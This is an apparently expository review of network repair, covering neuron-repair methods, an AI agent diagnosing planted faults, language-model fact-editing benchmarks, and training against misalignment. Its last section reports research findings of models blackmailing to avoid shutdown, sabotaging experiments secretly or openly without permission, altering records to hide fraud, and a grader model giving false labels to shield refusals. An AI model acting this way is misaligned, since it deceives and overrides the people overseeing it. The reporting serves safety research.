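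Methods that changed a network more tended to correct more errors but also break more correct answers. Among neuron methods, I-REPAIR corrected many errors and had an average negative flip rate of 4.05%, while the more cautious VERE had a rate of 0.06%. GenMuNN, which strictly limits its changes, broke almost no correct answers but corrected no errors on four of the five datasets. Apricot was an exception on the digit network, where its repair, described earlier, corrected over 70% of the errors and broke few correct answers. Apricot trains 20 extra networks on parts of the data and moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the networks that answer correctly. ProRepair was not among the 16 methods.

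Apricot's success did not carry over to larger networks. Its repair rate was 2.6% on ResNet18, which had 69 layers in this study, and it lowered DenseNet121's accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne, which adjusts a few suspect weights, corrected about 0.3% of DenseNet121's errors. You and colleagues conclude that current methods suit small networks better. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty, because each network had its own dataset and the larger networks had harder tasks. Before any repair, the digit network classified 97.9% of its test images correctly, compared with 65.5% for ResNet18.

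The tests also included REASSURE, which had small side effects. On the digit network, 0.14% of the test images, or about seven in 5,000, were classified correctly before the repair and incorrectly after it. REASSURE needs several consecutive fully connected layers, which LeNet5 has only near its output. The patch therefore probably acted on internal features, where the locality guarantee does not apply.

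A repair can also change how a network behaves under attack. You et al. tried to cause errors by making small changes to test images, and measured how often this worked. On the digit network, Apricot reduced the attack success rate by about 70% and Editable Training by about 80%. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, was one of the best methods at raising accuracy, but it made networks easier to attack on every dataset. You et al. suggest that it overfits to a small number of failing images.

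The effects on fairness were mostly small. The study measured the average gap between two groups in how often the network wrongly or rightly gave the favourable answer. On a dataset of faces, with race as the protected attribute, the gap was only 0.020 at the start, so small changes were large in percentage terms. 3M-DNN widened it by 44%, to 0.029, and INNER narrowed it by 34%, to 0.013. On a dataset of colour and non-colour pictures, INNER reduced a much larger gap from 0.319 to 0.293.

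You et al. also tried to limit side effects by combining the old network's answers with those of the repaired one, for example by averaging their confidence in each label. In the case they describe in detail, an Apricot repair of the face classifier, this reduced broken answers, unfairness and successful attacks while keeping accuracy fairly high, but it requires running two networks instead of one. Combining different repairs might also be worthwhile, because Apricot and another method, HybridRepair, corrected largely different errors.

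### An AI agent that diagnoses faults

The methods described so far start from a list of wrong answers. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (November 2026), Li, Cai and colleagues tested a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, that had to find the fault itself. It worked as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools. The agent could read a vision model's weights and run the vision model up to 50 times on batches of images, but could not train it. In most rounds, the agent was not told whether the vision model had a fault.

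The faults imitated mistakes that can happen when someone moves a model to a new system. For example, the images might arrive with their colours inverted, or a converter might store some weights in the wrong order. Li and colleagues scored each edit on images that the agent never saw:

recovery = (score after the edit − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score).

A recovery of 1 restores the original score, and a recovery of 0.8 or more counted as a repair. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. With so few sound models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 13%. No edit lowered a score by more than 0.03 points.

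The agent often found the fault by comparing a model with its own records. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel (one of the layer's feature maps) had during training. The agent ran the model on current images and measured these numbers again. For layer ℓ, Li and colleagues express the mismatch as

d = median over channels of |log(measured variance / stored variance)|.

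If the variance is usually four times its stored value, d is about 1.39. The first layer with an unusually large d is probably near the fault. Other clues help identify the cause. In one case, the measured mean was the negative of the stored one while the variances agreed, which suggested that the weights had the wrong sign. Reversing the sign restored the model.

Li and colleagues added exactly 6 to the constant term of the "background" class score in an object detector. The agent detected the change from the sum of the constant terms for all the classes. Training normally leaves this sum at about zero if the terms start near zero, but here it was 6.03, and all of the excess was in the background term. The agent subtracted the excess from that term.

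An edit like this carries over almost perfectly because it undoes the cause, which affects every input, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the model to the examples it has. When the fault was a swap of two neighbouring blocks in ResNet-50, the agent's recoveries were between 0.98 and 1.01. Fine-tuning all the weights on 500 labelled images had a median recovery of −2.05, so it lowered accuracy further, by about twice the drop the fault had caused. Across the whole study, 115 of the 124 correct diagnoses led to a repair, compared with none of the 13 wrong ones.

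When a model had two faults, the agent often missed the second. In some models, Li and colleagues shuffled the channels of one layer and flipped a filter in another. None of the 12 runs on a vision transformer or a segmentation model found the flipped filter. The scoring can still count a run as a repair when the agent misses a fault. In three runs on a vision transformer with inverted images and weights stored in the wrong order, the agent never found both faults, but all three counted as repairs because undoing the inversion alone gave a recovery of at least 0.92.

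The agent also missed faults when it had no reliable record of normal behaviour. All 12 faulty models that it declared sound were either vision transformers, which store no statistics on normal activity, or detectors whose stored statistics did not match their activity. When Li and colleagues gave the agent statistics from the sound vision transformer, it missed no faults and repaired 8 of 12 models instead of 4.

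An ordinary script can make many of these repairs if its author knows which faults to expect. Li and colleagues wrote one after seeing the agent's solutions, and it repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agent's 33. They then tested both on 15 models with five new kinds of fault, chosen because the script did not cover them. The agent repaired all 15 and the script repaired 4. Because of how the faults were chosen, this result shows the agent's flexibility more than any general superiority.

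Li and colleagues planted each fault in a working model, so there was always an edit that would restore the model almost completely. But as far as anyone knows, no earlier version of SqueezeNet classified the fox squirrel photograph correctly, so there may be no change to undo. A high success rate on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that an agent could correct errors that a network acquired in training.

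## Benchmarks of fact editing in language models

The facts in a language model are connected, so an edit to one of them has to change some other answers and leave the rest alone. Benchmarks since 2022 have tested both requirements. Editing methods nearly always install the requested fact, at least on the exact prompt used for the edit, but they update implied facts unreliably and often change related facts that should stay the same.

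### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. This locate-and-edit method looks for the part of the model that recalls a fact and changes the weights there.

To find that part, they ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added noise to the subject's name, which usually made the answer wrong, and restored one recorded state at a time to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the layer's feed-forward block,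 which processes each token separately.

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight table W of such a block as a store of keys k and values Wk, the same simplification that Hu and colleagues used to calculate the overlap between facts. They read a subject's key at the last token of its name. An edit takes three steps:

1. Average the key over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. Call the result k\*.
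2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that k\* returns v\*.

The last step uses the formula

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The added matrix is a single column times a single row, so it has rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all matrices that do this, Ŵ has the smallest total squared error on the other stored pairs.

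The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the model's keys usually vary. Suppose each key has two numbers. The first is about 1 for every name, and the second varies around zero with a typical size of 0.1. Pierre Curie's key is (1, 1), and the physicist Robert Millikan's is (1, 0). Without C, an edit to Curie would shift Millikan's value by half as much as Curie's. With C, the shift is about 1% as much, because the edit relies on the second number, which is unusually large for Curie.

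Meng and colleagues give an example in which they edit GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After the ROME edit, the model completed "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" by crediting Curie with the first vaccine, so the edit carried over to a quite different wording. The model still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, a mistake it had also made before the edit. Two other methods did worse. After constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, the model still completed the sentence about Curie by describing him as the discoverer of radium. MEND, in which a second network turns a training gradient into a weight change, moved Millikan to medicine too.

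The consequences of the edit are harder to judge. The ROME-edited model also wrote that Curie often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. This fits a medical career, but nothing in the edit supports it, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false. Each edit also works in only one direction, because a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact worded with Seattle first. Changing both takes two edits.

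### CounterFact and a stricter test of neighbours

To score such edits in bulk, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and with prompts about neighbours, similar subjects for which the original answer is true. They chose false statements because an editor can too easily install an answer that the model already finds likely. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For neighbours, the old answer has to stay more probable. The scores for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were:

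| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Constraining the fine-tuning protected the neighbours but nearly halved the success on rewordings. ROME seemed to escape this trade-off.

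Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found a side effect that CounterFact had missed. They used ROME to edit a smaller GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their stricter benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore puts the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives neighbour scores for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and includes MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

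| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model's score also fell, by 20 points, because a false sentence in the prompt can mislead a model that hasn't been edited. Each method should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same test. ROME was 4 points below the unedited model on the old test and 30 points below it on the new one, while constrained fine-tuning was 4 points below it on the old test and 9 points below it on the new one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's score fell from 76% to 14%. People often ask about one subject and then a similar one in the same conversation, so the new prompts are less artificial than they look.

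### Whether to edit where the fact is stored

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They traced each fact at several layers and made ROME edits at the same layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

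The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it seems because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so failures at that layer probably account for much of the variation. The near-zero correlations still count against ROME's assumption, and Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editors, models and measures. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in a fixed early-to-middle layer could overwrite them.

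A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited layer stored the fact. If the old association remains elsewhere in the weights, the model may still use it to answer other questions. This could be one reason edits fail to change the model's answers about implied facts, though the experiment did not test it.

### What follows from an edited fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the benchmark that uses the six kinds of question described earlier. It has more than 4,000 edits across 54 relations, such as sibling or capital, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. The scores include only edits that worked on the edited prompt, and only questions whose original answers the model knew. Even so, editing methods that change weights had average accuracies between 38% and 66%.

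After MEMIT edited GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered 29% of the questions whose answers follow logically from the edit, and 35% and 39% of the two kinds that combine the edit with another fact. It kept only 39% of the other facts it had known about the subject. Questions that used another name for the subject were much easier, and every editor scored at least 87% on them with every model. With ROME on GPT-J, the score on the logic questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more connected facts.

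Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a method that changes no weights. They put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and beat ROME by 29 points on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model could evidently draw many of the consequences when the fact was in its prompt, so weak reasoning can't explain all of the low scores of weight editing. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), performance falls as the number of logical steps from the edited fact grows.

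Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA and found that the model's old answer was the least common outcome, at 20.5%. The model answered with something like "unknown" in 45% of the failures and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. The sample appears to include facts that should have stayed the same, where the old answer would not be a failure, so old answers may be more common among failures on facts implied by the edit.

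### Scores when the model writes its own answer

Yang and colleagues edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions from standard datasets. The average success rate was 38.5% when the edited models had to answer without help from the tester. Success varied widely between methods. On Llama-2 7B, a restricted form of fine-tuning corrected 61% of the errors, ROME 59%, MEMIT 55% and MEND 33%. WISE and GRACE, which keep their edits outside the original weights, corrected 22% and 1%.

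Much of the loss came from what the models generated after the right answer. ROME scored 95% on Llama-3 8B when the tester cut each answer to the length of the correct one, but 48% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, produced the required "April 1st" but then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

Another part of the loss was a failure to generalise. Under otherwise lenient scoring, adding a task instruction before the same question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, because the instruction changed the features GRACE uses to recognise an edited prompt.

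### Ways to spread an edit to its consequences

Like MEND, PropMEND (Liu, Durrett and Choi) trains a second network to modify edits, but its goal is to carry an edit to the consequences of the new fact rather than to rewordings of it. The language model computes an ordinary training gradient on a sentence that states the fact, and the second network modifies this gradient before it changes the weights. The second network is trained to make the edited model correctly answer questions about the consequences. The table gives results on RippleEdits for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on questions whose answers do not appear in the edit.

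| Method | Implied facts correct | Facts that should stay correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Further training of all weights | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| PropMEND | 22.4% | 35.4% |

PropMEND improved both columns, so a wider reach does not always reduce accuracy elsewhere. But its score of 35.4% exceeds the unedited model's 27.7%. The editor evidently made the model better at answering questions of this kind, and that improvement can mask the loss of facts that the edit destroyed.

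PropMEND also transferred poorly beyond its training data. Liu, Durrett and Choi wrote new facts about invented people, such as that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and asked for the currency of the person's country of birth. Accuracy was 64.0% on the kinds of people and relations used to train PropMEND, but 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar ones.

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the consequences of an edit and inserts them into the model too. The researchers extracted rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept those that the language model rated as generally valid. Under one rule, a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse and inserts that person as Alice's mother.

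With MEMIT on Llama-3 8B, this raised the score on logic questions from 18.6% to 58.7%, while success on the edited fact fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. The share of correct answers about the subject's other facts, a measure of side effects, rose from 38.0% to 41.9% in that test but fell from 42.6% to 36.3% with fine-tuning on a small Qwen model. Dong and colleagues extracted rules for the same relations that the benchmark tests. Their gains show that an editor can install a consequence once someone has a rule for it, but not that an edit spreads on its own.

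### Under-reach and over-reach

An edit can fail to update facts it implies (under-reach) or change facts it should leave alone (over-reach). Most studies concentrate on one of the two. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both for five editing methods on GPT-J, using RippleEdits. The over-reach column counts only facts that the model got right before the edit.

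| Editor | Implied facts not updated | Facts wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 39.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 41.8% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 41.1% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 33.2% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 31.8% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit, which avoids directions used by known facts, updated more implied facts than MEMIT but also damaged more facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures, though none of the five editors came close to avoiding either failure. Five editors are too few to establish a general rule, but their results show no sign of a fixed trade-off between the two failures.

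The conflict is easier to see within a single method. Huang and colleagues grouped edits by how similar the keys of related facts were to the edited key. When the keys were more similar, edits did more damage to facts that should not have changed. Edits carried over to implied facts best when the keys were moderately similar, and less well when very similar keys needed different answers. This fits the earlier theory of overlapping keys, though the data show only a correlation.

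If overlap drives the side effects, a user could estimate them before making an edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted changes follow correlations among the model's internal features, which can differ from what people consider related. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts ripple effects from the overlap between facts, using one middle layer's response to each. On average, its scores correlated with the observed effects 62.2% more strongly than gradient-based forecasts did. This gain is relative, so it would raise a correlation of 0.30, for example, to about 0.49, which would still leave most of the variation unexplained. The method could help users choose which facts to protect, but its developers have not yet built it into an editor.

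The editor that Huang and colleagues propose plans the edited fact and its implied facts together. For each fact i it chooses a new value vᵢ by minimising

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The first term rewards values that produce the intended answers oᵢ. The second penalises large changes, especially when the fact's key is similar to that of a protected fact (dᵢ is high). The third makes the values of two facts more similar when their keys are close (sᵢⱼ is large), because one weight table can hardly return very different values for nearly equal keys. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

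If the planned values still do not produce the intended answers, the editor rejects the edit. Huang and colleagues report gains of at least 7.0% on measures of both propagation and preservation. Rejecting an edit protects the model but leaves the known error in place, so a fair comparison with other editors also has to count the rejected edits.

### Hundreds and thousands of successive edits

Most of the tests so far apply one edit and then restore the model, but a user maintaining a model would keep adding corrections. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models. At the end, restricted fine-tuning gave the right answer to 40.5% of the edited questions but kept only about 9% of unrelated answers. GRACE kept all unrelated answers but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. ROME and MEMIT lost nearly everything, with at most 0.2% of edits working.

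Later edits also erased earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues applied 100 MEMIT edits in five batches, success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as they applied the rest. In another test, on Llama-3 8B, MEMIT did better when all 1,000 facts were inserted in one batch than in smaller batches, but neither MEMIT nor restricted fine-tuning reached 30% success at any batch size.

AlphaEdit's designers had this problem in mind. To insert facts with keys K₁ and values V₁, it looks for the change Δ that minimises

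‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

P applies the null-space restriction described earlier, which in theory guarantees that the change preserves a stored sample of old facts. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and λ limits the size of the change. Earlier edits are protected only by a penalty on disturbing them.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests and went beyond the 3,000 edits at which those had stopped. After 2,000 edits, they confirmed the reported success rates on the edited prompts and their rewordings. They also confirmed a clear cost that the guarantee does not prevent. On CounterFact, the neighbour score fell from 89.5% to 69.0% in Llama-3 8B and from 83.4% to 75.7% in GPT-J. Success on the edited prompts then developed as follows:

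| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

The test checks which of two answers the model gives the higher probability, so a score near 50% is no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that about 5,000 edits had used up the available null space. But accumulating damage would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits. Four models also reached chance level at the same checkpoint, which could equally indicate a fault in that run. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

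Other tests give better evidence of lasting damage in Llama-3 8B. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 over 10,000 edits, dropping sharply after about 5,000. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, fell sharply at about the same point. GPT-J's scores fell much more gradually on most tests, though they had started lower.

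Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models produced incoherent text although their probability scores matched the published ones. They could not determine whether the editing or a bug in the text-generation code caused this.

### Editors on other kinds of model

An editing method that works on one model may fail on another. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of the edited CounterFact prompts in Qwen2.5-3B but on 45.3% in Gemma-2 2B. They attribute the failure to a step in Gemma that rescales the feed-forward block's output and so distorts the value the edit stored.

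AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result may be weak evidence about the method. Before any edit, Phi-3 ranked the false answer above the true one on 46% of the prompts, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models. A model of its size should get many of these facts right, so the test may not have worked properly on Phi-3.

Most language models write from left to right, but masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to two of these models, LLaDA and Dream. As in left-to-right models, the best place to edit was in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. When the new answer was a single token, edits worked about as well as in comparable left-to-right models.

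Edits failed much more often when the answer was longer. To change the footballer Lionel Messi's club to Inter Miami, for example, MEMIT optimises the edit while both words of the answer are blank. During generation, however, the model fills one blank first and then has to fill the other from a half-finished answer, which the edit was not optimised for. Park and Jo recovered much of the lost performance by including such half-finished answers in the optimisation.

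Testing on CounterFact would not have revealed this problem, because about 98% of its target answers are a single token in LLaDA's tokenizer. The figure is 17% for KAMEL, the dataset that Park and Jo used for longer answers.

### What an edit should imply

Scoring an edit on implied facts requires knowing what the edit implies. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that this is often unclear. Researchers have treated editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs given new information. The paper lists twelve open problems with this approach. One is that many edits have unknown consequences. Another is that common claims, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too imprecise to have definite consequences. The paper also questions whether language models have editable beliefs.

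Dong and colleagues give an example in which logic allows two answers. Suppose an edit makes two people siblings, and siblings must have the same father. Changing either person's father to match the other's would satisfy the rule, but only one of these changes can be true, depending on which family adopted whom.

RippleEdits has the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues give the rule that a person who gains a sibling also gains that sibling's mother. Elsewhere in the paper, their example of a fact that should stay the same is the identity of the musician Prince's mother after he gains a new sibling. A model that follows either principle could lose points under the other.

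False edits are harder to evaluate because there are no real facts to check their consequences against. If a model is edited to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it is unclear whether it should still say that he discovered radium. One of CounterFact's additional measures compares the edited model's text with texts about people who really have the new property. This measure would tend to reward the model for claiming that Curie developed a vaccine, which someone else might call a new error.

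Dong and colleagues respond by recording both revisions and letting the user or another system choose the one that suits the situation. This preserves the ambiguity but requires a choice for each such edit.

Another reply is to test true corrections, as Yang and colleagues did, because the other answers can then be checked against real facts. But this does not show which of those answers the model could have worked out from the edit. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that changing Messi's team might also change his country of residence. That is a sensible guess, but a model that kept the old country would not have made a logical error.

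Researchers can also construct cases with definite answers. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* proposes a partly synthetic setting that allows a more formal evaluation. The invented people of Liu, Durrett and Choi, such as Adam Jacobson, serve a similar purpose, because the model has no earlier facts about them to replace. But using invented people also leaves out the hard part of a repair, which is replacing something already in the model's output.

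The objection applies to implied facts, not to over-reach. Under any reasonable theory of belief revision, an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome should not also change Obama's birthplace to Rome. Ambiguity also cannot explain all of the under-reach. Unclear questions should lower every method's scores, yet on LLaMA, putting the new fact in the prompt scored 29 points higher on RippleEdits than writing it into the weights with ROME.

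## Training experiments on misbehaving language models

A fact edit replaces one answer, and a tester can usually look up what the new answer should be. Misconduct is harder to repair because it depends on the situation, and nobody can list every situation in which a model would misbehave. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that language models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of a model's developers or users. The usual remedy is further training on examples of good conduct. Such training can stop the misconduct in the test that revealed it but not in other situations.

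### Examples with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

The researchers first tried training examples that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) gave an AI a strong goal and the situation offered an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them, but the rate fell only to 15%.

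They then changed how the AI explained itself in the examples. They generated the answers with an added instruction to act openly, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted the instruction before training. The AI still declined in these examples, but it more often discussed the ethics of the choice instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%.

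Another dataset was quite unlike the test. In it, the user faces the dilemma, for instance because breaking a norm would help them reach a reasonable goal. The AI only gives advice and uses no tools.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI declines in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and discusses the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
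| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result of training on test-like dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the text. (The summary of *Teaching Claude Why* gives the rate after advice training as zero, but its comparison of variants implies about 1%.)

Kutasov and colleagues also left out steps when producing the advice data to see which mattered. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its "constitution", Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, it was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Advice about ethical dilemmas therefore did little by itself, and nearly all the benefit came from the quality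 of the answers.

It is less certain that the reasons in the answers made the difference, because rewriting an answer can also change its tone, length and advice, and the experiment did not vary these separately. Kutasov and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that the training taught ethical reasoning.

### Conduct outside the test dilemmas

The same models also went through an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training a model to behave well in dilemmas like those in the narrower test did not reduce misconduct on this assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without removing much of it.

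The same pattern appears in two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because the two models differ in many other ways.

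The improved training left other failures for testers to find. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new kinds of misconduct in models from several developers, including Opus 4.5 and later Claude models. They wrote simulated jobs for AI agents, ran each of three scenarios 20 times per model, and found the following:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models in this test did so secretly, but all of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly without permission, from 2 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 for Opus 4.6.
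- Several models altered company records in a way that could hide a founder's fraud. DeepSeek V4 did this in all 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 8 and Sonnet 4.6 in none.
- Opus 4.5 supplied a hesitant employee with evidence and draft wording for disclosing confidential safety results outside the company. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count this behaviour.

A fourth failure concerns models that grade other models. Lynch and colleagues asked various models to label whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions in 18 transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds. When told that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage such behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label "compliant" in 74.4% of calls. When told that developers would use "compliant" transcripts for this purpose instead, it gave the same transcripts the false label in 3.3% of calls. GPT-5.5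 gave false labels in 11.1% of calls under the first condition. The gap between the two models may exaggerate the difference between developers, because the transcripts came from a Claude model refusing over matters that Claude models often treat as morally important.

Training a model to act on ethical reasons may make this failure more likely as a side effect of the repair, but Lynch and colleagues did not test for this. They also did not run Sonnet 4 in the new scenarios, so we can't tell from their rates whether the improved training made any of the four failures more or less common. And because they adjusted the scenarios until some model failed, the rates are a poor guide to how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

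### Documents, rewards and penalties

Developers can also train a model on documents that describe good conduct instead of conversations that demonstrate it. Kutasov and colleagues used texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs instead of giving it examples to copy.

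Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents describing how it should behave can change what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much less benefit. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, a second on as many documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training. The models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly in tests where they acted as agents.

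Several differences between the two approaches might explain this. Anthropic's documents described in detail the character that the model would later play, while most of OpenAI's were general scenarios about AIs. OpenAI also did no safety training afterwards, so its experiment does not show what effect the documents would have when combined with such training.

The effects of rewarding good conduct carried over more widely in another OpenAI experiment. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model scored higher on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Even when the added conversations covered only health, the model improved on tests of deception and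 cheating in other areas. The benchmark count doesn't show how large the differences were, and the starting model had no particular known fault to repair.

Repairing a learned fault may be harder than preventing it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each run with a violation taught the model to follow the rules, and this carried over to a different kind of task. On 32 unseen tasks, the model completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a model trained without the penalty. But when Shen introduced the penalty only after a model had learned to break rules, it removed only some of the violations.

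### Emergent misalignment and the cues that bring it back

Kutasov and colleagues had to run experiments to find out what in Claude's training had led to the blackmail. Researchers who plant a fault themselves, as Shen did, already know its cause. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, broad misconduct caused by training on a narrow kind of bad example.

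In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested common remedies for misalignment. They found that a model could show no misbehaviour on the standard questions but misbehave again when a prompt contained cues from the faulty training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

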